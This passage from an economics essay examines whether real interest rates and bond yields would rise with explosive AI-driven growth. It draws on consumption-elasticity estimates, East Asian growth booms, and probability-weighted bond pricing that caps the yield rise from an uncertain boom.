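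Most of this research finds a small response. *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption* (Hall, 1988) concluded from American data that the elasticity "may even be zero and is probably not above .2". An elasticity of 0.2 means γ is 5. *Estimating the elasticity of intertemporal substitution* (Gomes and Paz, 2013) also describes the usual estimates as zero or close to it.

This research had a similar problem with two directions. *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution When Instruments Are Weak* (Yogo, 2004) gives an example from quarterly American data for 1947 to 1998. Predicting consumption growth from the real return on Treasury bills gave a 95 percent range of −0.14 to 0.28 for the elasticity, so γ, if positive, had to be at least 3.6. Predicting the return from consumption growth gave a range of −0.73 to 2.14 for γ itself. The two results for γ don't overlap, even though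 they come from the same data and the same theory.

Yogo traced the contradiction to a statistical weakness. An unexpected boom can change spending and returns at the same time, so researchers use only the part of each variable that people could have predicted beforehand. They predict this part from earlier data, called instruments, such as past inflation and interest rates. These instruments predict interest rates fairly well but quarterly consumption growth poorly. A regression that depends on predictable consumption growth therefore has almost no variation to use, which biases its estimates and makes its error ranges too narrow.

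He then used tests that remain valid when instruments are weak. In quarterly data for eleven developed countries, he estimated that the elasticity was below 0.5 in every country and could not distinguish it from zero. For the United States, the upper limit was about 0.2. If these estimates measure the elasticity in the theory, γ is at least 2 in all eleven countries and at least 5 in the United States.

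These values would strengthen the AI argument, because they imply much steeper slopes than the regressions on bond yields. Under the simple Ramsey rule, 28 extra points of growth would add 56 points to yields if γ is 2, and 140 points if γ is 5. Chow and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Michael Best and co-authors, who used the jumps in mortgage rates at certain loan sizes to estimate an elasticity of 0.1. With that estimate, γ would be 10 and yields would rise by 280 points.

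These numbers show that the theory fits the spending data badly, so they are not reliable forecasts. An elasticity near zero could mean that people hate uneven consumption, or that many households pay no attention to interest rates. Yogo rejected the model on American data when he required one elasticity to fit both Treasury bills and shares. He suggested that this might be because many households own no shares, so the average consumer is the wrong person to study. Gomes and Paz raise the related problem that researchers often use a rate of return that does not represent what households own.

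Chow and colleagues use survey forecasts of consumption growth directly, so they do not have to predict it from weak instruments. Their average slope of 0.53 implies an elasticity of about 1.9, almost four times Yogo's upper limit of 0.5. They report that macroeconomists usually choose an elasticity below 1 (γ above 1), while researchers who study asset prices usually choose one above 1. A low γ is the cautious choice for the AI argument because it implies a smaller rise in yields, and the slopes from bond yields are already at the low end. The spending data do not support a γ so close to zero that explosive growth would leave yields unchanged.

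### Beyond the range of the data

All these calculations assume that the relationship is linear, which Chow and colleagues themselves doubted for so large a change. A jump of 28 points is 56 times the half-point limit they set on revisions between surveys. Smaller revisions can add up over five years, but the estimates are still based on small changes.

Small changes in growth provide almost no evidence about whether the slope stays constant when growth rises a lot. Suppose the slope starts at 0.53 and halves with every five points of extra growth. After half a point, it would have fallen only to 0.49. That drop is less than half the smallest standard error in the regressions on changes, so no one could detect it in these data. Yet 28 extra points of growth would raise yields by 3.7 points, instead of 14.8 with a constant slope, and no amount of growth could raise them by more than 3.8.

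The theory itself predicts some curvature, but not much of this kind. The exact Ramsey rule compounds growth, so the line bends slightly downwards when γ is below 1 and upwards when it is above 1. The rise is 14.0 points instead of 14.8 with γ at 0.53, and 66 points instead of 56 with γ at 2.

With a starting slope of 0.53, for yields to rise by less than two points, they would have to stop responding to growth altogether after fewer than four extra points, when the economy was growing at about 6 percent a year. Anyone who thinks explosive growth would barely affect yields therefore needs an economic reason for the response to fade so early, because statistical caution alone shows only that it might.

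### When the sign is unstable

When the sign of the slope is uncertain, a larger rise in growth makes the effect on yields harder to predict. If the slope could be anything from −0.3 to +0.3, a one-point rise in growth changes yields by at most 0.3 points, so the direction hardly matters. A 28-point rise could change them by more than 8 points in either direction. If the true slope is zero, no rise in growth, however large, will affect yields.

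The historical record contains an example almost this stark. In an online appendix, Lunsford and West filtered out movements lasting less than ten years and compared the American short-term real rate with consumption growth, after allowing for uncertainty about consumption and inflation. With γ set to 1, the theory predicts a slope of 1. They found a slope of 1.02 for 1951 to 2016, but −0.01 for 1910 to 2016. The published range around the second estimate, which seems to be about one standard error either way, runs from −0.34 to +0.33. For a 28-point rise in growth, that range implies anything from a 9.5-point fall in the real rate to a 9.2-point rise.

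The correlations change in much the same way. The correlation between ten-year averages of GDP growth and the real rate was −0.15 for 1890 to 2016 and +0.61 for 1950 to 2016. The data therefore appear to support the theory if the sample begins after the Second World War, but not if it begins in the nineteenth century.

We should expect some of this instability with a low R² and a short record. In the imaginary economy the true slope is 1, but a researcher with seven independent observations would find a negative slope about 22 percent of the time, and one with 29 observations about 4 percent of the time. The two American samples that Hamilton and colleagues used contain seven and 29 business cycles, so a negative correlation in the seven-cycle sample is weak evidence that the true slope is negative.

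Chance is a less convincing explanation for the productivity results. Lunsford and West's correlation between productivity growth and the real rate was −0.55 over the long sample, with a 90 percent range of −0.70 to −0.39. After 1950 it was −0.23, with a range of −0.61 to +0.14, so the later data are consistent with a modest positive correlation but aren't evidence for one. The correlation between growth in hours worked and the real rate was +0.31 over the long sample and +0.81 after 1950. If AI growth would resemble past productivity growth more than past growth in hours, the positive slopes from GDP forecasts may be the wrong ones to multiply by AI growth.

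In theory, faster growth does not have to raise interest rates either. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around major AI model releases, though they offer several explanations compatible with higher expected growth.

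The best statistical evidence that the slope is positive is that all sixteen of Chow and colleagues' estimates for ten-year yields are above zero. These regressions share most of their data, so they count as far fewer than sixteen separate confirmations. A sceptic who accepts that the slope is positive but calls it small has to explain why it would be smaller than 0.07, or why it would shrink so quickly as growth rose. Doubting that the slope is positive requires neither explanation, and a larger growth forecast doesn't answer that doubt.

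## Did economies growing near 10 percent a year have higher real rates?

Japan from the early 1950s to 1973 and China after 1992 both grew by about 9 percent a year, but bank deposits in both countries paid ordinary savers roughly nothing after inflation. Capital earned much more. In China, buildings and machinery returned between 10 and 20 percent a year, depending on how the return is measured.

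These booms should be the best available test of whether real rates keep rising with growth, because their growth was so far above the usual 2 or 3 percent. Chow and colleagues list China and the East Asian economies, along with the industrial revolution, as future work. They had not attempted this work because past real rates are so hard to measure.

### What savers earned

With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, the Ramsey rule puts the real rate at 10 percent when growth is 9 percent. Japanese depositors earned far less. Yülek's *On the Financial Repression in Japan During the High Growth Period (1953-73)* explains that the government capped deposit rates, and three-month deposits paid 4 percent a year while consumer prices rose by an average of 4.4 percent. The government also kept the bond and share markets small and restricted moving money across the border, so households had few other places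 to put their savings.

Economists call such policies financial repression. The San Francisco Fed points out that when a government fixes interest rates below the market level, higher inflation generally means a lower real rate. Changes in real deposit rates under repression therefore reflect inflation more than they reflect expected growth.

Yülek was arguing against the economists McKinnon and Horiuchi, who denied that Japan had repressed its interest rates. They measured inflation by wholesale prices, which rose by only 1.3 percent a year, and on that measure deposits earned close to 3 percent after inflation. Consumer prices suit the Ramsey rule better, because the rule compares what a saver could consume today with what she can consume later.

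Japanese companies paid more for loans than depositors received, but still less than the rule implies. Bank lending rates averaged about 7.6 percent between 1962 and 1973, or about 3 percent in real terms according to Yülek. The true cost was higher because banks made borrowers leave part of each loan on deposit. A company that borrowed at 7.6 percent and had to keep a quarter of the loan in an account earning 4 percent paid 8.8 percent on the money it could use. If it had to keep 40 percent there, it paid 10 percent. That puts the real cost at roughly 4 to 5.5 percent, on loans that carried some risk.

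The government did not control a few rates, including those on very short loans between financial institutions and on telephone bonds. Both were generally above bank lending rates, which suggests that controls held other rates down. But to give lenders a real return of 10 percent, these uncontrolled rates would have had to stay above 14 percent, almost twice what banks charged companies. The short-term rate is also a poor guide to expected growth, because it was high partly due to big city banks having lent too much and needing cash.

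South Korea's government temporarily changed course in September 1965, when it doubled the rate on time deposits from 15 to 30 percent, according to K-Developedia, an online archive of Korean development. Inflation over the next few years was a little over 10 percent, so these savers earned a very high real return during a boom. This is weak evidence for the Ramsey rule, because the government had set this rate too, to draw savings out of the informal "curb" market. It raised the lending rate only to 26 percent, so banks were paying some depositors more than they charged borrowers. In the 1970s, it again held bank rates below the market level.

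Taiwan's income per person grew by about 8 percent a year between 1965 and 1990. In 1961, according to Taiwan's central bank, one-month deposits paid 5.4 percent and the basic lending rate was 16.2 percent. The bank's figures for that year include no market yield for ten-year government bonds, which would be the most useful number to compare with bond yields today.

China combined fast growth with low deposit rates on a much larger scale. *Growing Like China* (Song, Storesletten and Zilibotti, 2011) reports that GDP per person grew by about 9 percent a year from 1992 to 2004. Chinese households kept their savings mainly in bank deposits, which on average paid almost nothing after inflation. Investment averaged 39 percent of GDP, and saving was even higher.

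Fast growth with low rates was common outside East Asia too. Escolano, Shabunina and Woo compared interest rates with growth rates between 1999 and 2008 in *The Puzzle of Persistently Negative Interest Rate-Growth Differentials* (2011). Interest rates were about one percentage point above growth in large advanced economies, but more than seven points below it in other countries. For a country growing at 6 percent, that gap implies a real rate below −1 percent. They concluded that most of the gap came from real rates well below the market level, possibly because of financial repression, and that catch-up growth contributed fairly little.

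### What capital earned

Bai, Hsieh and Qian (2006), in *The Return to Capital in China*, thought China's financial markets were too undeveloped to reveal the return on capital, so they calculated it from the national accounts. Roughly half of national income went to the owners of capital, and the capital stock was worth about 1.67 years of output. With 10 percent a year for depreciation, the return is

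0.50 / 1.67 − 0.10 ≈ 0.20

or 20 percent a year. The full formula also adds any rise in the price of capital goods relative to other prices.

Calculated this way, China's return was about 25 percent from 1979 to 1992 and about 20 percent after 1998. It stayed high even though investment rose from 30 percent of GDP in 1978 to 42 percent in 2005. In 1998, it was well above the return in most other economies in a sample of 52.

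However, an investor could not have earned 20 percent, because the basic estimate includes taxes and profits from market power and leaves out the money companies tie up in inventories.

| Measure for China | Annual real return |
|---|---|
| Basic estimate after 1998 | About 20% |
| The same calculation if firms charge 10% above marginal cost | 14% |
| With inventories and without urban housing, before taxes | 15% to 20% |
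| With inventories and without urban housing, after taxes | About 10% |
| Bank deposits, from Song and colleagues | Close to 0% |

The after-tax figure of about 10 percent is closest to what business owners took home. It also matches the Ramsey rule's prediction for 9 percent growth, but this is weak support for the rule because returns on capital include compensation for risk that a safe bond doesn't pay. A poor country with little capital per worker may also have high returns for reasons unrelated to its future growth.

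A ten-point gap between the returns on business capital and deposits would normally close, because savers would move their money into businesses. Song and colleagues explain that it persisted in China because banks preferred to lend to state-owned firms, even though private firms were more productive. Bank loans paid for less than 10 percent of private firms' investment, compared with more than 30 percent for state firms, so private firms had to fund their growth mainly from their own profits.

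In their model, growing private firms draw workers away from state firms, which shrink and need fewer loans. Workers keep depositing their savings, so banks have to invest more of the money in foreign bonds. The deposit rate therefore equals the return on foreign bonds, even though the average return on capital at home stays high. Consistent with this, China's foreign reserves grew from 5 percent of GDP in 1992 to 46 percent in 2009.

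### Borrowing from the rest of the world

Even without interest-rate controls, a boom in one small country need not raise its interest rate. Gourinchas and Jeanne (2007) set out the standard theory in *Capital Flows to Developing Countries*. A small country that can borrow freely abroad pays the world interest rate, so the slope between its own growth and its interest rate is zero. If its people expect to become much richer, they borrow from foreigners and raise their consumption at once. Their consumption then grows only as fast as consumption in the rich countries, so the Ramsey rule holds at the world rate.

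But the fast growers borrowed far less than this theory predicts. Between 1980 and 2000, output per worker grew by 5.4 percent a year in South Korea, which received almost no net capital from abroad. In Madagascar, output per worker fell by 1.3 percent a year, yet net inflows averaged 6 percent of output. Gourinchas and Jeanne studied 69 developing countries and found that those with faster productivity growth attracted less foreign capital. In the published version of their paper (2013), they traced this pattern to national saving. Countries that grew quickly also saved a great deal, so they needed less foreign money.

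Other economists have offered reasons for the high saving. Benhima (2008) argues that people in fast-growing countries invest more at home and, because that investment is risky, also buy foreign bonds as a cushion. Schroth (2016), in *Capital Flows to Developing Countries: Is There an Allocation Puzzle?*, emphasises that scarce consumer credit makes it hard for households to borrow against future income.

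### Saving that rises with growth

*Saving and Growth* (Carroll and Weil 1993) uses the standard model to simulate a permanent rise in productivity growth from 2 to 3 percent. Saving fell immediately, as consumption smoothing implies. With γ at 1, it stayed below its old level for eight years, and with γ at 4, it never recovered.

Carroll and Weil found nearly the opposite. In five-year averages for up to 64 countries between 1958 and 1987, higher growth tended to come before higher saving. In South Korea, growth averaged 6.1 percent and the saving rate 10.4 percent from 1960 to 1974. From 1975 to 1987, growth averaged 5.3 percent and the saving rate 27.8 percent. Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong also grew fast first and saved heavily later. Much of this evidence comes from a few Asian economies, though. In one comparison across countries, leaving out Japan, Hong Kong and South Korea cut the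 estimated link between growth and saving by about 40 percent and made it smaller than its standard error.

This saving is harder to reconcile with the AI argument than the low deposit rates are. Government controls can explain why depositors earned nothing, but in the theory, people who expect to be much richer and earn nothing on their savings should spend more now. East Asian households saved a lot without high interest rates, whereas the standard model can produce high saving during a boom only if rates are high enough to reward it. In one set of simulations that Carroll and Weil cite, real rates could exceed 50 percent a year.

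One explanation, from the economist Franco Modigliani, is that growth raises national saving by making each generation richer than the last, so the young save more for retirement than the old spend. This explanation works best if individual workers' incomes grow no faster in a booming economy than in a stagnant one, an assumption Carroll and Weil doubt. The assumption would be even less plausible at 30 percent growth, when most workers' incomes would probably rise rapidly.

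Carroll, Overland and Weil (2000), in *Saving and Growth with Habit Formation*, suggest instead that people judge their consumption against what they are used to, so faster growth can raise saving. Weak pension systems, an ageing population and poor access to credit may also have raised saving, especially in China.

Poor access to credit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Carroll and Weil found something similar among American households. They used age, education and occupation to predict how fast each household's income would grow in the 1980s. Each extra percentage point of predicted growth went with additional wealth of almost 5 percent of a year's income. The sample had only 287 households, and the effect shrank when they controlled for income, but larger surveys showed an effect in the same direction. People who choose careers with rising pay may be more patient than others.

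### A boom with no outside lender

A worldwide AI boom would differ from Korea's because the world as a whole cannot borrow from anyone, so interest rates would have to adjust instead. AI would also speed up growth in the richest countries, whose growth sets the world rate in Gourinchas and Jeanne's model. The small response of local rates to local booms is therefore no reason to expect world rates to respond little to a global one. If the boom reached only a few countries, others could lend to them, but an economy as large as the United States could not borrow heavily without raising the world rate.

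Post-war Japan resembles a worldwide boom more closely than South Korea after 1980 does, because capital controls forced Japanese savers to finance nearly all of the country's investment. Japan would have been an excellent test if the government had not intervened in domestic interest rates.

Controlled rates are also a poor measure of what savers expected. A Chinese household that accepted a real return of zero had few alternatives, whereas a fund that buys a 30-year inflation-linked Treasury bond could have bought shares or foreign bonds. Low deposit rates in fast-growing economies are therefore weak evidence against the AI argument.

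The saving behaviour is a more serious problem for the AI argument. China could send its surplus abroad, but in a worldwide boom the extra savings would have nowhere else to go. If the whole world saved more as it grew, real rates would have to be lower than the Ramsey rule predicts, low enough for companies and governments to borrow the extra money. Still, East Asian saving rose during and after years of fast growth, while the AI argument concerns people who expect fast growth that hasn't started. The East Asian record therefore gives a reason to expect real rates to rise less with growth during an AI boom, but less reason to expect this beforehand.

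A gap between capital returns and safe rates could also recur, though probably for different reasons than in China. If new data centres returned 20 percent a year, American companies could sell bonds to build more of them, and competition for savings would also raise government bond yields. Credit would have to be much scarcer than it is now to produce a gap like China's. Risk is a more likely cause, since investors may accept a low safe return when the more profitable investments could fail.

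These cases provide evidence on returns to capital at growth rates up to 9 or 10 percent a year, but almost none on the yields of freely traded safe bonds. A reliable long-term market yield from Japan in 1960 would have been very useful for estimating how much yields rise with growth. If growth rises from 2 to 10 percent, a slope of 1 adds 8 percentage points to the yield, a slope of 0.53 adds 4.2, and a slope of 0.07 adds only 0.6. The Japanese yield could also have helped show whether the slope flattens as growth rises, because a slope that started at 0.53 and halved with every five points of growth would add 2.6 points instead of 4.2.

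Even then, growth of 10 percent is only a third of the 30 percent AI benchmark. Going from 2 to 10 percent covers 8 of the 28 points between 2 percent and that benchmark, and no large economy has sustained growth near 30 percent.

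## What changes when explosive growth is only a possibility?

If investors give explosive growth a 20 percent chance of arriving within 30 years, it can raise the yield on a 30-year bond by at most about 0.74 percentage points in the standard model, even if the growth would be unlimited. A boom that everyone knew would start in ten years would raise the same yield by almost 19 points. Multiplying a slope by 28 points of growth is roughly right for a boom that is certain to happen, but it badly overstates the effect of one that may never come.

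### Averaging prices instead of yields

Take a bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in T years and cannot default. What a household will pay for it today depends on how much the dollar will be worth to it when it arrives. In each possible future, that is marginal utility in year T divided by marginal utility now, marked down for impatience. The price is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each future:

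price = average of [e^(−ρT) × (consumption in year T / consumption today)^(−γ)]

If only one future is possible, this formula reduces to the Ramsey rule. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below use continuously compounded growth rates and yields, so a 30 percent growth rate means growth of about 35 percent over a year.

In this example, ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1. If consumption is sure to grow by 2 percent a year for 30 years, the bond costs 40.7 cents and yields 3 percent. If growth is sure to be 2 percent a year for ten years and 30 percent for the next twenty, consumption ends up almost 500 times as high as today. The dollar is then worth so little that the bond costs only 0.15 cents and yields 21.7 percent.

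Now suppose the boom has a 20 percent chance of happening. The price is

0.8 × 40.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 ≈ 32.6 cents

and the yield is 3.74 percent. It is tempting to average the two yields instead, which would give 6.7 percent. But a bond with that yield would cost about 13 cents, and the payment is worth 32.5 cents to the household for the sake of the no-boom future alone. Everyone would want to buy at 13 cents, and the price would rise.

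In their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues make the same point in financial terms. The real rate reflects expected growth, but with each future's probability reweighted by marginal utility. In this example, the reweighting reduces the boom's probability from 20 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

### The yield ceiling

The same steps give a limit on how far any possible boom can raise a yield. Let p be the probability that the boom happens before the bond matures. The futures without it still contribute 1 − p of the old price. The futures with it contribute something too, but however fast the growth, they can't contribute less than nothing. The new price is therefore at least (1 − p) times the old one, and converting prices into yields gives

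largest rise in yield = −ln(1 − p) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 20 percent chance of a boom can take at most 20 percent off the price of the bond. Spread over 30 years, that loss is worth 0.74 percentage points a year.

| Chance of a boom before the bond matures | Ceiling for a 10-year bond | Ceiling for a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.74 points |
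| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23.0 points | 7.7 points |

These ceilings equal the extra yield on a bond that has probability p of paying nothing. A lender who expects to lose everything in one case out of five breaks even by collecting 25 percent more in the other four, which takes an extra 0.74 points a year for 30 years. An economic explosion acts like a total default because, even though the government repays the lender on time, a dollar is worth very little to people who have become hundreds of times richer.

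Andrews and Farboodi derive the same term more formally. Their model contains a date at which financial assets stop mattering, and a bond's yield depends on the probability that this date comes before the bond matures. They point out that bond prices would be the same whether the date marked human extinction or the start of unlimited consumption.

If the boom has the same chance of starting each year, the most it can add to a bond's yield is roughly that yearly chance, whatever the bond's maturity. A 1 percent yearly chance can add at most about 1.0 percentage point, and a 4 percent yearly chance at most about 4.1 points.

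The very large yields in the AI debate would occur only if explosive growth were close to certain. In the example with the boom in year 10 and γ at 1, a 50 percent chance of the boom adds 2.3 percentage points to the 30-year yield, a 90 percent chance adds 7.6, a 99 percent chance adds 14.3 and certainty adds 18.7. More than half of the total rise comes as the probability goes from 90 to 100 percent. Even a small chance of ordinary growth supports the bond's price, because the dollar it pays would then be worth 270 times as much as in the boom.

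The ceiling applies only to the effect of a possible explosion, and it holds only if expected growth in the other futures is unchanged. Suppose investors also came to believe that AI would raise growth from 2 to 3 percent a year even without an explosion. With a slope of 1, that belief would add one point to the 30-year yield, more than a 20 percent chance of an explosion could add. A rise in yields above the ceiling would therefore not refute the model, because it could reflect expectations of this smaller increase in growth.

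### A 20 percent chance with different slopes

The table below compares simple multiplication with the average of prices for the same 20 percent case when the slope is smaller. In the multiplication, expected growth over the bond's life rises by 3.7 points, which is 20 percent of 28 points for two-thirds of that time.

| Slope (γ) | Rise in 30-year yield by multiplication | Rise by averaging prices | Share of the 0.74-point ceiling |
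|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the textbook example | 3.7 points | 0.74 points | Almost 100% |
| 0.53, Chow and colleagues' average | 2.0 points | 0.70 points | 94% |
| 0.19, their lowest estimate | 0.7 points | 0.47 points | 63% |

These figures are worked examples from the standard model, and no published study estimates them. They assume that everyone shares the 20 percent forecast, that the boom either starts in year 10 and lasts until the bond matures or never starts, and that a typical household shares in it fully. They also treat the historical slope as a measure of γ. If errors in the growth forecasts flattened that slope, the true γ is higher and the rise in yields is closer to the ceiling.

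Cutting the slope by almost half, from 1 to 0.53, lowers the rise by only 0.04 points. People in the boom would value an extra dollar at about 1/20 of what it would otherwise be worth to them if the slope is 0.53, and at 1/270 if it is 1. Both fractions are so small that the boom contributes almost nothing to the price of the bond, so changing the slope has little effect. Raising it to 5, as some of the consumption studies would suggest, adds less than 0.01 points.

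For the same reason, the speed of the boom matters little. With a slope of 1, annual growth of 10 percent after year 10 would raise the yield by 0.58 points, growth of 20 percent would raise it by 0.72, and growth of either 30 or 100 percent would raise it by 0.74.

Probability has a much stronger effect. Raising the chance of a boom from 20 to 50 percent triples the rise in the yield. Timing also matters, because a late boom has less time to make people rich. If the boom starts in year 25 instead of year 10, the slope makes a real difference again. The yield then rises by 0.54 points with a slope of 1, 0.37 points with a slope of 0.53, and 0.16 points with a slope of 0.19.

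If explosive growth were certain, errors in the slope would matter more than a low R². With only a 20 percent chance of explosive growth, the slope matters less and other influences on yields matter more, because a rise of 0.74 points is smaller than the recent unexplained rise in the American natural rate.

The claim by Chow and colleagues that explosive growth would outweigh every other influence on interest rates holds only if investors think such growth is likely. Low yields can be strong evidence that investors don't widely see explosive growth as almost certain within the life of a long bond, but they are poor evidence that investors give it less than a 10 or 20 percent chance.

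### The 2023 model

In their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues also built a model in which the arrival date of transformative AI was uncertain. They took their main forecast from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated when there might be enough computing power for transformative AI. After smoothing, the forecast gave it a 2 percent chance of arriving in each year until 2030, 3 percent a year through 2036 and 4 percent a year through 2052.

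They then assumed that the AI had a 15 percent chance of being unaligned and causing extinction, and an 85 percent chance of raising growth to 30 percent a year. Until the AI arrived, the economy would grow at 1.8 percent a year. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, the 30-year real rate in the model was 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if transformative AI was impossible.

That rise of 3.1 points is close to the most the forecast could produce. The yearly chances add up to a probability of about 63 percent over 30 years, so the formula gives a ceiling of about 3.3 points with continuous compounding. With annual compounding, which the 2023 model and the next table use, the ceiling is 3.5 points. The table's last column comes from the 2023 post, and the other figures are calculated from the yearly chances.

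| Forecast of transformative AI | Chance within 30 years | Ceiling for the 30-year rate | Rise in the 2023 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 16% | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 31% | 1.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043, the main forecast | 63% | 3.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 50% within ten years | 87.5% | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 50% within five years | 98% | 15.3 points | 13.0 points |

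All five results are between 80 and 90 percent of the ceiling. They fall short mainly because some booms begin only a few years before the bond matures, so people are not yet rich enough by then for an extra dollar to lose its value.

The ceiling also explains why the AI's safety makes so little difference to the rate. When Chow and colleagues raised the probability that the AI would be unaligned from 0 to 100 percent, the 30-year rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. The higher rate is the ceiling, because a bond payment is worth nothing after extinction. The payment is also worth almost nothing after twenty years of explosive growth, so extinction takes away much value only where the boom would have come late. We could therefore infer from a high yield that investors expected some enormous change, but not whether they expected explosive growth or extinction.

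Chow and colleagues use the last two rows of the table to argue that markets are "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. But a 50 percent chance within five years produces a 13-point rise only because the same yearly chance continues afterwards. By year 30, the probability that transformative AI still hasn't arrived is one half to the sixth power, or less than 2 percent.

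Many people with short timelines don't think this way. They may believe that AI will either transform the economy soon or run into obstacles that delay it for decades. If investors gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the next five years and no chance after that, the ceiling for the 30-year yield would be only 2.3 points.

A ten-year bond tests that belief better. Suppose growth has a 50 percent chance of jumping to 30 percent in year 5 and otherwise stays at 2 percent. The ten-year yield would rise by 4.7 points with a slope of 1, by 3.0 points with a slope of 0.53 and by 1.2 points with a slope of 0.19. The first two increases would be hard to miss, but the third would be within the range of ordinary movements. The historical slope therefore matters most for booms that are near enough to affect a short bond but leave little time for consumption to grow before the bond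 matures.

### Uncertainty about growth

People who are unsure how rich they will be tend to save more, in case things go badly. Economists call this precautionary saving, and it lowers real rates. If growth follows a bell curve, the Ramsey rule gains a third term, which appears in the November 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues in a different notation:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²Var

Here g is average growth and Var is the variance of growth, the square of its standard deviation. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth in normal times at 2 percentage points. With γ at 1, the new term then lowers the real rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

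Could the uncertainty around AI be large enough to hide a boom? Suppose average growth rose from 2 to 30 percent, adding 28 points to the yield with γ at 1. For the variance term to cancel the whole rise, growth would need a standard deviation of about 75 points if each year's growth were independent of the last:

½ × 0.75² ≈ 0.28

Consumption would then shrink in roughly one year out of three during the greatest boom in history, which no one in this debate expects.

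Lasting uncertainty is far more powerful. If nobody knows whether AI growth will settle at 10, 30 or 50 percent a year, a low figure lowers consumption in every later year as well. Independent yearly surprises partly cancel out over 30 years, but an error about the lasting growth rate accumulates. The precautionary term is then ½γ² × T × variance, as in the more detailed model of Andrews and Farboodi, where it increases with the period over which the uncertain growth lasts. Over 30 years, a standard deviation of only about 14 points would cancel the 28-point rise:

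½ × 30 × 0.137² ≈ 0.28

A standard deviation of 14 points around a forecast of 30 percent growth seems modest for something so unprecedented, but it would be enough to cancel the boom's effect on interest rates. A higher γ reduces the standard deviation needed, because the effect of precaution depends on the square of γ while the effect of average growth depends on γ itself. The standard deviation needed is about 10 points when γ is 2, 6 points when γ is 5, and 19 points when γ is 0.53.

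Slow-growth futures influence the yield so strongly because a dollar is worth much more in them. Suppose growth over the next 30 years is equally likely to be 2 or 30 percent, for an average of 16 percent. With γ at 1, a dollar paid at the end would be worth more than 4,000 times as much in the slow future as in the fast one. Almost all of a 30-year bond's price therefore comes from the slow future, and its yield is 5.3 percent. If growth were certain to be 16 percent, the yield would be 17 percent. For a 100-year bond, the yield would be only 3.7 percent, close to the 3 percent it would be if slow growth were certain.

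This is an example of a well-known result by the economist Martin Weitzman. As *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) summarises it, someone unsure which constant discount rate is right should use the lowest possible one for the very distant future. Climate economists use the same logic to value damage many decades from now. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) discounts futures with low consumption less than those with high consumption, and finds the overall rate by averaging the discount factors (the equivalent of bond prices) rather than the rates.

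### Uncertainty needs a bad outcome

The 14-point result depends on the extreme end of the bell curve, which is a serious weakness. With average growth of 30 percent and a standard deviation of 14 points, the futures that contribute most to the bond's price are those in which consumption shrinks by about 26 percent a year for 30 years. That would leave people with less than a thousandth of what they consume today. The bell curve gives an outcome this bad a chance of around 1 in 50,000, but an extra dollar would be worth so much to people that poor that this possibility largely determines the result.

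If growth could be anywhere from 2 to 60 percent, uncertainty could not push the yield below 3 percent. People would be at least as rich in every possible future as in the ordinary one, so the bond could never be worth more than it was before. According to Chow and colleagues, news always increases the real rate if it raises consumption in some futures and lowers it in none, so the rate can fall only if the news also makes some futures worse.

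The bell-curve formula can even give the wrong sign for a one-sided gamble, because it treats the boom as if an equally large collapse were also possible. In the 20 percent case, yields rise by 0.74 points, but the formula would predict a fall of almost 5. The multiplication adds 3.7 points for higher average growth, and the formula would subtract 8.4 points for the variance in consumption. The ceiling already includes the uncertainty about whether the boom will come, so subtracting a variance term for it would count that uncertainty twice.

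Once AI brings a real chance of a bad outcome, the result changes quickly. Suppose that it has a 20 percent chance of causing a boom so large that the bond payment becomes worthless, and a 20 percent chance of leaving consumption at half its normal level when the bond matures. With γ at 1, the dollar is worth twice as much in the bad future, which exactly makes up for its being worth nothing in the boom. The yield doesn't move at all:

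0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1

The bad future doesn't have to be a catastrophe. With normal growth of 2 percent a year, consumption would rise by about 80 percent over 30 years, so half that level would be only 9 percent below today's consumption. That would be a grim result after three decades, but a long depression, a war over AI or a badly managed loss of jobs could plausibly cause it. If γ is 2, consumption would only need to be 29 percent below normal.

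Chow and colleagues tested a milder version by giving the economy a 20 percent chance of falling into permanent zero growth by 2053, while keeping their main forecast of AI. This reduced the rise in the 30-year rate from 3.1 to 2.1 percentage points. They considered that chance of stagnation unrealistically high, but they treated stagnation as separate from AI. The case is harder for them if the same technology that might cause explosive growth also makes a long decline more likely.

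Disasters that people survive and disasters that kill everyone therefore affect bonds in opposite ways. Survivors of a collapse would value a safe payment, so the risk of a collapse raises bond prices and lowers yields. The risk of extinction lowers prices and raises yields. If investors worry about both, the effects could cancel out even though each is large.

Lasting uncertainty should also lower the interest rates that bonds imply for distant years more than those for nearer years, because its effect increases with time. Andrews and Farboodi looked for this difference in American inflation-linked bonds around AI model releases, using the rates implied for 10 to 20 years ahead. They found an overall shift in rates, but no difference between nearer and more distant years that they could distinguish from chance. Changes in lasting uncertainty therefore seem to have had little effect on yields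 around those releases. However, the test assumes that uncertainty follows a bell curve, and it measures only changes, so yields could have reflected a large amount of uncertainty all along.

### Separating risk from timing

In the standard model, γ measures both how much people dislike having their consumption change over time and how much they dislike risk. These attitudes can differ: someone might be happy to be poor now and rich later but hate gambling. Recursive preferences use a separate number for each. Chow and colleagues, citing a 2023 paper by Joel Flynn and co-authors, say that under such preferences the link between growth and real rates still depends on how much people dislike changes in consumption over time. But a possible boom changes both average growth and risk, so risk aversion affects the result too.

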